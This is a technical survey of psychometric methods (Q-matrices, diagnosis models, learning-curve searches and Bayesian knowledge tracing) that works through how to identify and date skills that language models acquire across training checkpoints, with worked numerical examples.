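A simulation by Gu and Xu shows that a test can fail to determine its items' guess probabilities even with plenty of data. They gave 100,000 simulated test-takers ten items. One item required only the first skill, one required only the second, and eight required both. This breaks the third condition, because the two skills have identical columns in the last eight items. The true guess probability was 0.2 for every item, and Gu and Xu's first estimates for the two single-skill items were very close to that. But values of 0.32 and 0.05, with a slightly different mix of profiles, fitted the answers exactly as well. The other eight items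 couldn't rule these values out, because they don't separate people with one skill from people with neither.

Having too few items per skill does less damage. Gu and Xu also considered a test with two items for each of two skills and no items that required both. The answers to this test determine all the values unless the two skills are statistically independent, meaning that having one makes the other neither more nor less likely. If the skills are independent, as they are when all four profiles are equally common, infinitely many sets of values fit the answers. Exact independence is unlikely among language models, which tend to be good or bad at many things together.

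The first condition is probably the hardest to meet when designing a test for checkpoints. Benchmarks of multi-step problems may contain few items that require just one skill, so researchers would have to write some. Single-skill items are often unnecessary for more flexible models, in which having some of the required skills already raises the chance of success. Gu and Xu prove that a weaker set of conditions is enough for these models at all but exceptional parameter values.

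The conditions also describe only what could be learned from unlimited data. The study of financial models had exactly three questions per concept, which is the minimum before allowing for noise.

The assumption that every profile occurs usually fails for a single training run. Adding other models can supply some of the missing profiles, especially if the models come from different families. Arda and colleagues looked for pairs of skills in which models with the second skill usually had the first, but not the reverse. Any two of five model families shared only 9% to 31% of the pairs found in either, which suggests that the families acquire different combinations of skills. With many skills, however, no collection of models is large enough to cover every profile. Liu and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees their method will find the right table as the data grow, if every profile occurs.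 But with 28 skills, their 2,765 models could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible profiles.

### Using answers to correct an entry

Once researchers have a draft table, they can check each entry against the answers. De la Torre and Chiu published a common method in 2016, known as the discrimination index. It works as follows:

1. Fit a diagnosis model with the draft table and estimate each test-taker's profile.
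2. For one item, work out the success rate of the test-takers with each profile.
3. For each possible set of skills, group the test-takers by which of those skills they have, and calculate how much the success rate varies between the groups.
4. Keep the smallest set of skills that explains nearly as much variance as the full set.

Take an item that in fact requires only skill A. Test-takers with A succeed 80% of the time, those without it succeed 20% of the time, and the four profiles are equally common. The average success rate is therefore 0.5:

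| Proposed entry | Success rate in each group | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| A | With A 0.8, without A 0.2 | 0.09 |
| B | With B 0.5, without B 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B | Neither 0.2, A only 0.8, B only 0.2, both 0.8 | 0.09 |

For "A", each group is 0.3 away from the average, so the variance is 0.3² = 0.09. For "B", the variance is 0 because half the people in each group have A. Adding B to A explains no more of the variance, so the researchers keep "A".

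Noise in real success rates makes the choice less clear. Suppose there are only ten test-takers with each profile. By chance, 7 of those with only A answer correctly, as do 9 of those with both skills and 2 in each of the other groups. "A" still explains 0.09, but "A and B" now explains 0.095. If the rule is to keep the smallest set that explains at least 95% of the maximum, "A" falls just short at 94.7%, and the researchers wrongly add B. The method also starts from profiles estimated with the draft table, so mistakes in one part of the table can lead to mistakes elsewhere.

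Chiu's 2013 method uses residuals, the differences between predicted and actual answers. For each possible entry, it predicts success (1) for everyone who has all the listed skills and failure (0) for everyone else, then adds up the squared residuals. With 100 test-takers per profile and the original success rates, the expected total is 80 for "A", 200 for "B" and 140 for "A and B". Adding B to A makes the fit worse because the method then predicts failure for people with only A, who usually succeed. The method therefore doesn't need a 95% rule, but small samples can still produce wrong entries.

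When researchers check every entry in the table, noise can lead to many wrong changes. A table with 903 items and 28 skills has 25,284 entries, so wrongly changing only 1% of them would introduce about 250 errors. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing each change on answers they didn't use to find it, or by splitting the models into two halves and checking whether both lead to the same change.

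### Combining text with answers

Liu and colleagues used the text of the problems to limit how freely the models' answers could change the table. They grouped 903 competition-style mathematics problems by the similarity of their questions and solutions, which gave 28 groups of at least ten problems. In the draft table, each problem required only the skill of its own group. They then assumed each entry had a 90% chance of being right and used the models' answers to revise it.

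The draft's influence is quite weak. A change to the draft becomes more likely than not if it raises the log-likelihood (a measure of how well the table fits the answers) by about 2.2, which is less than 0.001 per model across 2,765 models.

Three examples show what the revision did:

- A problem about powers of the imaginary unit kept its original skill, complex numbers.
- A problem about the point on a curve nearest the origin had "range of functions" in the draft and gained "solve equations". The solution does involve solving one.
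- A problem about two quadratic equations with a common root lost "complex numbers" and gained "solve equations" and "range of functions". The researchers argue that complex numbers appear in the solution but that solving the problem doesn't depend on them.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers wrote them after seeing the changes, and people can often find a reason why a mathematics problem involves a given skill. A stronger test would compare the draft and revised tables on answers not used to make either one.

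In simulations, the method recovered the table well after Liu and colleagues replaced 10% of the true entries with coin flips. In their hardest case, they used 30 skills, 1,000 items, 500 test-takers, and slip and guess probabilities of 0.3, and placed less trust in the draft table. The method still found the exact set of skills for 86% of the items. It found the full 30-skill profile for only 51% of the test-takers. With 3,000 test-takers, the table was almost perfect, but the share of correct profiles rose only to 61%. More items would help to determine each person's profile.

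The real data were less favourable than the simulated data. Half the simulated items required only one skill, which makes identification much easier. The simulated slip probabilities were 0.2 or 0.3, but the estimates for the real problems averaged about 0.5, so a model with every listed skill would still fail about half of them. The hardest problems had the highest slip probabilities, which may mean that the table is missing skills those problems require, or that having a skill isn't all or nothing.

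In *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had language models propose tables, used a neural diagnosis model to compare how well the tables predicted students' answers, and had experts improve the prompts. The test had 26 questions about heat and temperature, with answers from about 614 students. The tables' columns were common misconceptions instead of skills, but the method is the same.

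The first prompts worked badly. For example, the models flagged misconceptions about heat whenever the word "temperature" appeared in a question. The researchers added rules, such as checking that a misconception would plausibly lead to a wrong answer. Five specialists in physics education then labelled five questions and explained their reasoning, and the final prompt included these examples. Writing a few examples takes much less expert time than labelling a large set of questions.

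The best table came from GPT-5's most confident labels and had an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.717 for the experts' table. In a direct comparison, GPT-5's confident labels included 41 of the experts' 76 links and 52 that the experts hadn't listed. Some of these extra links may be real misconceptions that the experts missed. But Zhang and colleagues tried dozens of tables on a single test, so part of the best table's advantage may be luck, and they note that a better fit doesn't show that a table describes how students think. Moving the extra links to random places in the table would be a useful check. If the predictions stayed just as good, the particular links would not be the reason for the improvement.

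### SkillEval

Arda and colleagues' SkillEval is a much larger attempt, with 3,811 models, 9,523 items from five benchmarks and 100 skills. GPT-4o-mini first named an average of 2.9 skills per item, which gave 13,276 different phrases. The researchers then merged phrases with similar meanings into 100 groups, one for each skill. An item requires a skill if at least one of its phrases is in the group for that skill. After merging, items had an average of 1.5 skills. Skills had an average of 139 items, but 36% had fewer than ten.

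To check the table, three annotators with engineering degrees judged 780 links between items and skills. A majority accepted 83.6% of the links, which is fairly good for an automatically built table, though about one in six was wrong by this standard. The annotators judged only whether each listed skill was necessary, so the figure doesn't account for skills missing from the table.

AUC on new items stayed between 0.716 and 0.721 with anything from 50 to 500 skills, so the answers were of little use in choosing the number of skills. The researchers chose 100 partly because a shorter list is easier to interpret.

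SkillEval's ability estimates had a correlation of 0.96 between training runs, compared with about 0 for a method with unnamed dimensions, so its results can be compared from one run to the next. This consistency doesn't show that the skills are real, because every run used the same table, and a table with many wrong links could also give stable results.

The fixed table makes predictions on new items slightly worse: SkillEval had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.75 for the method with unnamed dimensions. Arda and colleagues explain that the other method can use all its dimensions for every item, whereas SkillEval can use only the skills in the table. On items for which the training data already included other models' answers, both methods scored about 0.82. Ordinary item response theory, with one ability per model, scored 0.86. However, it estimates a separate difficulty for every item, while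 SkillEval infers difficulty from the text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using one ability instead of many.

Another result bears more directly on checkpoints, which would be new test-takers for a system like SkillEval. For 200 models new to SkillEval, predicting answers from an average skill profile gave an AUC of 0.68. Using 7,618 answers from each model to estimate its own profile raised the AUC only to 0.69. Most of the ability to predict which items a model gets right came from knowing which items are hard. The individual profiles did help predict overall benchmark scores, reducing the average error from 0.095 to 0.042.

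The researchers also tested whether the skills add information beyond simpler scores. They measured how well a model's estimated mastery of a skill matched its accuracy on new items for that skill, after removing the effect of its overall accuracy. The average correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled the links between items and skills within each benchmark. The correlation fell to 0.135 when they removed the effect of accuracy on each benchmark, and to 0.021 when they removed the effect of accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 subtasks. The 100 skills therefore seem to repeat much of the information in the subtask scores.

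The skills also transferred poorly to one of the benchmarks. Arda and colleagues retrained the system without two of the five benchmarks and predicted answers on those two with an AUC of 0.469, slightly worse than chance. They then used the predictions to choose a model for each question. This did about as well as always using the strongest model on one benchmark, but worse than choosing at random on the other, IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. Some of IFEval's skills were missing from the remaining training data, but most of its items required only skills that were still there. The same skill name may therefore cover different abilities in different benchmarks.

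Despite these problems, the profiles are somewhat useful in practice when all five benchmarks are in the training data. Choosing a model for each new question according to its skills gave 65.7% correct answers, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest model.

### Whether one table can serve every checkpoint

All these methods assume that a question requires the same skills from every test-taker. This may be false during training, because a model can learn a shortcut before it learns the intended skill. Suppose a multiple-choice question gives a plate's area as 300 cm² and asks for its radius. A common mistake is to divide by π and forget the square root, which gives about 95 instead of 9.8. If the wrong options come from mistakes like this, the right answer will often be the smallest number. An early checkpoint might learn to choose the smallest option, and a later one might do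 the calculation. Both would answer correctly, and if the table lists only the radius skill for this question, the methods would credit both checkpoints with it.

Finished models already seem to solve some items in different ways. Arda and colleagues describe two items that each have two skills in the Q-matrix:

| Skills the model has | Book-trading puzzle | Urdu writing task with a word limit |
|---|---|---|
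| Both | 74% | 93% |
| First only | 33% | 97% |
| Second only | 22% | 42% |
| Neither | 10% | 12% |

Solving the puzzle usually requires two skills, following a sequence of events and tracking who has which object. The writing task is also linked to two skills, keeping to a word count and adapting dialogue into Urdu, but the first is enough by itself. Each item's row in the Q-matrix has two 1s, which don't show whether the item requires both skills or either one. The diagnosis model has to supply that rule, and DINA always assumes that an item requires both.

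Researchers could estimate a separate table for each stage of training, but each stage of a single run has few checkpoints, so they would need many runs. The skills might also change meaning from one table to the next. If "radius" referred to a shortcut in the early table and to a calculation in the late one, it would make little sense to say when the model learned "radius".

It is probably better to keep one table, add the shortcut as a separate skill, and treat either skill as sufficient for the items where the shortcut works. Researchers would then need items that separate the two skills. For a plate with an area of 2 cm², the radius is about 0.80 cm, and forgetting the square root gives 0.64, so the smallest option is no longer right. A checkpoint that succeeds with large plates but fails with small ones is probably using the shortcut. Researchers also need items that require only the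 shortcut, such as questions on a subject the checkpoint hasn't learned where the smallest option is right. A similar design can help show whether a model recognises the purpose of a test or only its format.

This works only for shortcuts that researchers think of. To look for others, they could estimate one table from the early checkpoints of many runs and another from the late ones, then compare the entries. If an item moves from one group to another, the model may have learned to solve it in a new way, though noise can also move items. Researchers could write new versions of that item and see whether the early checkpoints fail them.

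## Using learning curves to split or merge skills

If a Q-matrix correctly assigns only one skill to a group of items, learners should get steadily better at those items as they practise. A sudden dip in success partway through may mean that some of the items require a second skill that the learners have only just started to use.

A well-known example of splitting a skill comes from students learning to write a function's parameters, the names of its inputs, in the programming language Lisp. *Most of the Time, It Works Every Time* (Goldin and Galyardt, 2018) describes the data, which Corbett and Anderson published in 1995. On their first attempts, students got the first parameter wrong 30% of the time and later parameters wrong 55% of the time. Both error rates fell almost to zero with practice. Students started on the later parameters after about five opportunities with the first, so a single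 combined curve would fall, jump when the later parameters began, and fall again, whereas two separate curves would both fall.

### The Additive Factors Model

To tell a real dip from noise, researchers need a model of what the curve should look like. The usual choice is the Additive Factors Model (AFM), which comes from the same work as *Learning Factors Analysis*. For one learner and one item, its formula is:

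log-odds of success = α + Σ q_k × (β_k + γ_k × t_k)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P), where P is the probability of success. Log-odds of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 50%, 73% and 88%. The term α is the learner's general proficiency. For each skill k, q_k is the item's entry in the Q-matrix, β_k is the ease of the skill, γ_k is its learning rate, and t_k is the number of times the learner has already practised it.

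For example, an average learner (α = 0) practicing a skill with an ease of −1 and a learning rate of 0.3 has a 27% chance of success at the first attempt, 62% after five practice opportunities and 88% after ten.

*Exploration of the Robustness and Generalizability of the Additive Factors Model* (Effenberger, Pelánek and Čechák, 2020) lists the assumptions behind the formula. Every practice opportunity counts the same, whether the learner succeeded or failed. All learners improve at the same rate, and their log-odds of a correct answer rise linearly with practice. Unlike in the DINA model, practice in one required skill can make up for a lack of practice in another. The model also treats items with the same row in the Q-matrix as equally difficult, which causes false splits.

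### Searching for a better table

*Learning Factors Analysis* uses the AFM to search through alternative tables. The search works as follows:

1. Researchers fit the AFM with an existing Q-matrix and score the result.
2. Experts list difficulty factors, features that might make some items harder than others. In geometry, one factor could be whether the student has to use a formula backwards.
3. For each skill and each factor, a program makes a new table that splits the skill in two, with one new skill for the items that have the feature and one for the items that don't.
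4. The program fits the AFM to each new table and scores it with AIC or BIC.
5. It picks the best-scoring table that it hasn't yet tried to split further, makes all the possible splits of that table, and repeats the process until the scores stop improving.

This is a best-first search, so the program can return to an earlier table if splitting skills in the current one produces no better table. It can also merge two skills, or add a skill to some items while keeping the skills they already have. A merge makes sense when two skills have such similar curves that modeling them separately improves the fit too little to justify the extra parameters.

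The 2006 paper tested the search on 4,102 answers from 24 students on 115 steps of geometry problems. The search increased the number of skills from 15 to 18 and lowered BIC from 4,285 to 4,249. The paper misprints BIC's formula, but under the correct one, each parameter adds a penalty of 8.3 points with this many answers, so a new skill with its own ease and learning rate adds 16.6. BIC fell because the three extra skills improved the fit by more than their combined penalty.

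A search weakens the evidence from a fall of 36 points, which would be strong if the researchers had planned a single comparison in advance. BIC's penalty depends on the number of parameters in a table, not on how many tables the program has tried. With 15 skills and ten factors, the first round alone could produce 150 tables, and the best table's score may be partly due to luck.

Predicting answers that the search hasn't used is a better test. *Automated Student Model Improvement* (Koedinger, McLaughlin and Stamper, 2012) ran a version of the search on eleven datasets, from mathematics to second-language learning. In at least ten of them, the search found a table that predicted held-back answers better than the original table did. Liu and Koedinger tested one discovered split in a classroom.

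The search doesn't always favour more skills. Goldin and Galyardt describe an analysis of geometry problems in which students either found a shape's area or used the area to find a length, such as a radius or height. Treating these as separate skills improved predictions for circles but not for other shapes, such as triangles and trapezoids. This may be because finding a circle's radius from its area requires a square root, while finding a triangle's height does not.

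### False splits and missed splits

Nobody knows the true list of skills for real students, so Goldin and Galyardt simulated students whose skills they had chosen themselves. They set up 75 situations with two true skills and 15 with one, and repeated each 500 times. They then checked how often the AFM and two alternatives led to the right table. Performance Factors Analysis counts a student's earlier right and wrong answers separately, and its "recent" version gives more weight to the latest answers. The researchers accepted a second skill only if it improved AIC by more than 10 points. The table shows how often each model led to the right choice:

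| True number of skills | Students | AFM | Performance Factors | Recent-Performance Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 100 | 89.0% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Two | 20 | 66.5% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| One | 100 | 80.7% | 71.6% | 97.1% |

The order of practice made a large difference. When students finished one skill before starting the other, the combined curve had a clear dip. When they alternated between two skills with typical learning curves, the combined curve was smooth, and the AFM found both skills only 41% of the time. With 20 students, that rate fell to 19%.

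Using the AFM also led to false splits. In one test, students practised a single skill, but the wrong table assigned the first half of their practice to one skill and the second half to another. For a typical skill, the AFM selected the wrong table more than 75% of the time. Goldin and Galyardt suggest that the bend in the learning curve causes this. Success rises quickly and then levels off. The AFM fits each skill with a straight line in log-odds, so two lines fit the bend better than one.

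Real items also differ in difficulty, which can make even a meaningless skill look useful. Effenberger and colleagues had data from 5,800 students on 85 programming puzzles. They invented between one and ten skills, assigned each to a random tenth of the puzzles, and added them to the Q-matrix. The predictions improved in 60% of these experiments, though only slightly on average. The AFM has no term for the difficulty of a single puzzle, so a random skill can improve predictions if its puzzles happen to be easier or harder than the rest.

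Giving every item its own difficulty addresses this problem. When Effenberger and colleagues did this, the difference in prediction error between their most and least detailed tables shrank from 0.011 to 0.002. Most of the detailed table's apparent benefit had come from differences in item difficulty.

Researchers can also hold back whole items when they fit the model, because a skill that only records how hard certain items are doesn't help predict answers to new ones. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Identifying Knowledge Components* (2025) uses the AFM to compare the skills GPT-4o-mini assigned with teachers' learning objectives on held-back questions. For each of 646 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o-mini suggested five topics, reworded them with verbs from a standard list of learning goals, and picked one as the skill.

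Even a fair test of predictions can favour the wrong estimates. In *Better Model, Worse Predictions*, Čechák and Pelánek (2021) simulated students' answers using a known ease and learning rate, then predicted the answers of new students. Estimates that were too close to zero predicted these answers better than the true values did. This happened because the predictions treated every new student as average, the usual practice when ability is unknown. When abilities vary widely, a group's success rate is closer to 50% than an average student's chance of success, so estimates that are too close to zero match it better.

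### Scoring each skill separately

If an item requires several skills, a wrong answer doesn't show which of them the student lacked. Many studies count the wrong answer as a failure on all the skills. A student who writes a correct loop but makes a mistake in a comparison then seems to be bad at loops, and the learning curve for loops may look flat.

In *Using LLMs for Knowledge Component-level Correctness Labeling in Open-ended Coding Problems*, Duan, Kankaria and colleagues (2026) used language models to label each skill separately. Their data came from 246 students who wrote Java programs for 50 problems. For each student's first attempt at a problem, the model identified which skills the program used and labeled whether the student had applied each one correctly. It marked a required skill as wrong if it was missing from the program.

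With 18 skills defined by experts, GPT-4o's labels made the learning curves more regular, raising the average r² (the share of variation that a smooth curve explains) from 0.25 to 0.38. The AFM's AUC for new students rose from 0.53 to 0.62. These gains don't prove that the labels are right, and the AUC scores may not be comparable because new labels can change what the AFM has to predict.

Agreement with people is more direct evidence. Two of the researchers labelled 80 programs without seeing the model's labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.86 with each other and 0.74 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's agreement with the researchers is good enough for many purposes, but some of the remaining errors could be systematic. If a labelling model often misses one kind of mistake, for example, the search could create a false skill or hide a real one.

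### A proposed version for training runs

What follows is a proposal for running this search on a language model's checkpoints. The formula could stay almost the same, with new meanings for its terms:

| Part of the search | With students | With training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | One student | One training run |
| Observation | One attempt during practice | One checkpoint's answer to one item |
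| Practice | Earlier opportunities to use the skill | Tokens seen so far, or relevant documents seen so far |
| Difficulty factor | A feature of the problem | A feature of the item |
| Item difficulty | Often left out | A separate term for every item |

Tokens are easy to count, but at any checkpoint the count is the same for every skill. If practice is measured in tokens, it is probably best to use the logarithm, so that each doubling of the training text counts as one unit of practice. Counting relevant documents would give each skill its own amount of practice, but researchers would need access to the training text and a rule for what is relevant. It's also unclear whether reading a document is practice in the sense that solving a problem is.

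A hidden skill can show up as a dip in students' combined learning curve because students meet some skills later than others. Checkpoints wouldn't produce this dip, since every checkpoint can answer every item and each point on the curve is an average over the same items. This is closest to the simulations in which students alternated between skills. There, false splits were rare and the AFM often missed real ones, but the simulated items had no individual difficulties. A search over checkpoints could still produce many false splits if its model leaves out item difficulties.

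Another problem is that a straight line in log-odds fits a sudden jump badly, and Minniti and colleagues found that their small network learned individual tasks quite suddenly. Researchers could replace the learning rate with a separate value for each checkpoint, shared by all the items that require the skill. The curve could then take any shape, but researchers would have more parameters to estimate.

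### An invented example: translate, then capitalise

One task that Liu and colleagues tracked through pretraining is translating a word and then writing it in capitals. In one version "hello" becomes "BONJOUR", and in another "bonjour" becomes "HELLO". Suppose researchers start by treating both versions as one skill, and someone proposes the direction of translation as a factor.

The rest of this example is invented. There are four training runs with five checkpoints each, and each checkpoint answers 100 items in each direction, which makes 4,000 answers. The table gives the share of right answers into English, followed by two possible results for French:

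| Tokens seen | Into English | Into French, if it is only harder | Into French, if it is a separate skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 12% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 billion | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| 40 billion | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| 80 billion | 73% | 50% | 18% |
| 160 billion | 88% | 73% | 27% |

Accuracy is lower in French than in English in both cases, so that alone doesn't show whether French is a separate skill. If French is only harder, its log-odds are always 1 below those for English, and the two lines are parallel. If it is a separate skill, its line has half the slope of the English line, and the difference grows from 1 to 3.

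The researchers now split the skill and look at the change in BIC, where a fall favours the split. On average, these success rates would give roughly the following changes:

| What is true | AFM without item difficulties | AFM with a difficulty for every item |
|---|---|---|
| French is only harder | Falls by 150 | Rises by 7 |
| French is a separate skill | Falls by 790 | Falls by 44 |

Without item difficulties, the researchers would split the skill in both cases, wrongly in the first. The decision to split therefore depends on comparing one learning rate with two in models that give every item its own difficulty. The split adds only one parameter, which raises the BIC penalty by 8.3 points, so it improves BIC only if the lines have clearly different slopes.

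The researchers should then check the result on a new run. BIC treats the 4,000 answers as independent, but neighbouring checkpoints tend to make the same mistakes, so the 44-point fall in BIC overstates the evidence. They could fit both versions to three runs and see which better predicts the fourth. To avoid the problem that Čechák and Pelánek describe, they should estimate the fourth run's general level from some of its answers instead of assuming that it is average.

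This comparison can still miss a separate skill that the language model learns later but at the same rate. A straight line that starts later looks exactly like one that starts lower, so the AFM would fit the delay as greater difficulty. Using curves instead of straight lines would help if the language model learns each skill in a sudden jump, because moving a curve down doesn't change when the jump happens. Training runs on different text would also help. Researchers could count pages where the English word comes before its French translation separately from pages with the reverse order, and check whether each count predicts success in the matching direction.

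Even a correct split doesn't show which part of the task differs between the two directions, but the model's wrong answers can help identify it. If the model answers "bonjour" when it should answer "BONJOUR", it has translated the word but not capitalised it. If it answers "HELLO", it has capitalised the word but not translated it. If items that ask only for a translation show the same difference between directions, the split probably belongs to translation.

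Separate tests of translating and capitalising may not measure the same skills as the combined items. Liu and colleagues found that in 22 of 76 cases, a combined task reached the accuracy threshold before at least one of its parts. In three of these, it reached the threshold before both parts, and all three involved finding a first letter. The separate first-letter test used examples like "the cat went up the tree", while the combined items started from a single word, such as "AFGHANISTAN". The longer text may have made the separate test harder.

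### Factors that nobody proposes

The search can split items only by features that someone has listed. If nobody lists the direction of translation, the program may not split the skill, or it may split it by a feature that correlates with direction, such as answer length, and give the new skill a misleading name.

A reasonable list of factors can omit an important one. Suppose that experts studying addition list only the position of each digit in the answer. The search could separate units from tens, but not sums that involve carrying from sums that don't, because both occur in the same positions. Kangaslahti and colleagues isolated carrying without giving their method that feature, but they recognised it because they had already labelled every digit that involved a carry. In their English model, they named the groups by looking at parts of speech and typical examples, so after finding a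 group they still had to work out what its members had in common.

That method would also take a lot of compute at a larger scale, since it needs frequent checkpoints and repeated calculations on the model's weights. Researchers could use less compute by looking for items that improve much earlier or later than the AFM predicts, and asking experts or a language model what those items share. Every suggestion adds another chance of a false split, so researchers should write new items with and without the proposed feature and test the split on those.

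## Dating when a skill is acquired during training

Once researchers have a Q-matrix, they can ask when a model acquired each skill. The acquisition point is the checkpoint at which they judge, by a rule stated in advance, that the model has learned the skill. Success on a skill's items often rises over several checkpoints, so the acquisition point depends on the rule.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

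Tutoring programs make a similar judgement to decide whether a student needs more practice. Many use the method from Corbett and Anderson's *Knowledge tracing* (1994), now called Bayesian knowledge tracing. It assumes that a learner either knows a skill or doesn't. Two of its four parameters for each skill are the familiar guess and slip chances, g and s. The other two describe learning:

- The prior is the chance that the learner knows the skill at the start.
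- The transition chance, T, is the chance that a learner who doesn't know the skill learns it before the next opportunity.

If L is the current probability that the learner knows the skill, the method updates it as follows:

After a right answer: L′ = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]

After a wrong answer: L′ = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)]

Before the next opportunity: L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Each of the two answer formulas is the probability that the learner has the skill and gives this answer, divided by the total probability of the answer. The last formula adds the chance that the learner has picked up the skill in the meantime.

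A tutor applies the transition after every answer, because students learn from the questions. A checkpoint doesn't change while it answers, so the transition should apply only between checkpoints. *Modeling the Learning That Takes Place Between Online Assessments* (Baker, Gowda and Salamin, 2018) made the same change for a course in which students watch videos between sets of problems. Its version predicted the next answer with an AUC of 0.699, compared with 0.677 for the usual one. That version also gave each problem its own guess and slip chances, so the timing of the transition may explain only part of this small gain.

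Suppose the prior is 0.3, the guess chance 0.2 and the slip chance 0.1, and a checkpoint gets four of five items right. A model with the skill would produce these answers with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.0656, and a model without it with probability 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0013. The new estimate is:

(0.3 × 0.0656) / (0.3 × 0.0656 + 0.7 × 0.0013) ≈ 0.96

With a transition chance of 0.1, the estimate rises from 0.956 to 0.961 before the next checkpoint. If the researchers applied the transition after every answer instead, they would get 0.99 with the wrong answer first and 0.98 with the wrong answer last, although the order of the questions should not matter.

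How strongly five items indicate whether a model has a skill depends on its answers. Three right answers out of five would raise the estimated probability that the model has the skill only from 0.3 to 0.38, because a model without the skill would get three right nearly as often as a model with it.

The standard method also doesn't allow for forgetting. If the next checkpoint got only one of the five items right, the estimate would fall from 0.96 to 0.03, because the method would treat the earlier right answers as lucky guesses. Models can lose skills during training, so researchers should probably add a chance of forgetting, as Khajah does. They should also adjust the transition chance for uneven gaps between checkpoints. A chance of 0.1 per 20 billion tokens becomes 0.19 over 40 billion.

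### Why different parameters can fit equally well

Researchers have to estimate the four parameters, and a curve of average accuracy isn't enough to do it. Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, showed that the average chance of success after j transitions is:

P(correct) = 1 − s − A(1 − T)^j, where A = (1 − s − g)(1 − prior)

The prior and the guess chance affect the curve only through A, so a higher guess chance can make up for a lower prior. With the slip and transition chances both at 0.1, these three sets of values give the same curve:

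| Prior | Guess chance | Accuracy at the start | After 5 transitions | After 10 transitions | Transitions until half the learners know the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0 | 41% | 61% | 73% | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 41% | 61% | 73% | 4 |
| 0 | 0.41 | 41% | 61% | 73% | 7 |

Accuracy is identical throughout, but the typical acquisition point moves by six checkpoints. *Identifiability* (Beck and Chang, 2007) described this problem for student learning, and Van de Sande traced it to the use of averages.

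Each learner's individual answers can distinguish the three cases. If 46% of the learners know the skill at the start and nobody guesses, about half will get nearly all of five items right and the rest will get none right. If nobody knows the skill and everyone guesses, most will get about two right. *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2017) therefore argues that Beck and Chang's example was not a true identifiability problem. Researchers can avoid the problem by fitting the method to each learner's sequence of answers.

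A language model acquires a given skill at most once during a training run, so a single run provides very little evidence about the prior or the transition chance. Researchers could estimate them from many runs, or assume that similar skills share the same values.

Some fitted values also make no sense. If the guess and slip chances sum to more than 1, a right answer lowers the mastery estimate. Van de Sande also shows that T must stay below 1 − s/(1 − g), which is 0.875 in the earlier example, because otherwise a wrong answer can only raise the estimate. *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles* derives such limits and builds them into the fitting procedure.

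### Looking back for the moment of learning

Knowledge tracing estimates whether a student knows a skill now, not when the student learned it. In *Detecting the Moment of Learning*, Baker, Goldstein and Heffernan (2010) estimated the chance that a student learned a skill at a particular step. They started from (1 − L)T, where L is the chance that the student already knew the skill before the step and T is the chance that a student who didn't know it learned it at that step. They then updated this estimate using the student's next two answers.

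With the parameters from the earlier example and L at 0.3, this chance is 7% before the researchers look at later answers. It rises to 17% if the next two answers are right and falls to 0.2% if both are wrong. The chance stays low even after two right answers because the student may have known the skill already. If L is 0.05, two right answers raise the chance to 47%.

Baker and colleagues then trained a regression to predict these probabilities from what the student did at the step, such as asking for a hint or taking a long time, without using later answers. The predictions correlated with the original probabilities at 0.45 in one tutor (232 students) and 0.40 in another (4,187 students). Nobody had an independent record of when the students learned, so these correlations only measure how well the regression reproduces the calculation, not whether the calculation finds the right moment.

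The researchers also measured how sudden learning was by dividing a student's highest probability for a skill by the average. Among the skills in the second tutor, ordering integers had the most sudden learning and solving algebraic equations had the least. The researchers suggest that broad skills look gradual because students learn their parts at different times. If so, gradual learning could be a reason to split a skill. But in the first tutor, the skill with the most sudden learning was entering a correct answer into a box, which students got right 1,485 times out of 1,488. A few early slips followed by perfect answers had produced false moments of learning.

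Researchers who study a finished training run don't need the regression, because they already have the answers from all the later checkpoints. They can calculate how likely each possible acquisition point is. Take a run with the same four parameters, in which four checkpoints get one, three, four and five of the five items right:

| Checkpoint | Right answers | Mastery estimate from answers so far | Mastery estimate from all answers | Chance that this is the first checkpoint with the skill |
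|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 5 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 | Below 1% |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 61% |
| 3 | 4 of 5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 38% |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 | Below 1% |

Suppose a skill counts as acquired when its mastery estimate reaches 0.95. The estimate based only on the answers up to each checkpoint reaches that level at checkpoint 4, and the estimate based on all the answers reaches it at checkpoint 3. The single most likely acquisition point is checkpoint 2. The last column is probably the most useful result to report, because it shows that the choice between checkpoints 2 and 3 is quite uncertain.

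These percentages assume that the model acquired the skill in one jump. A model that improved gradually could give the same answers, and the method would treat the gradual improvement as uncertainty about when a jump happened. The method also assumes that the answers are independent, so mistakes that neighbouring checkpoints share will make the dates look more certain than they are.

### Hidden states of a network in training

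Knowledge tracing is a simple hidden Markov model. A state changes over time, the chance of each change depends only on the current state, and researchers see only noisy signs of the state. Here the state is whether the learner knows the skill, and the signs are the learner's answers.

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) fitted hidden Markov models to statistics of neural networks' weights during training, instead of to the networks' answers. They recorded 14 statistics at each checkpoint, such as the average size and spread of the weights, and used BIC to choose the number of states. For most tasks, they used 40 runs that differed only in random seed.

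In one task, a small network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It first memorised its training examples and only later got new ones right. Some training runs went directly from the starting state to the state where the network could solve new examples, while slower runs passed through one or two other states first. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and the runs that spend longer in it learn more slowly. Adding a component that stabilises training and using smaller batches of examples made the network learn about 30 times faster, and the detours disappeared.

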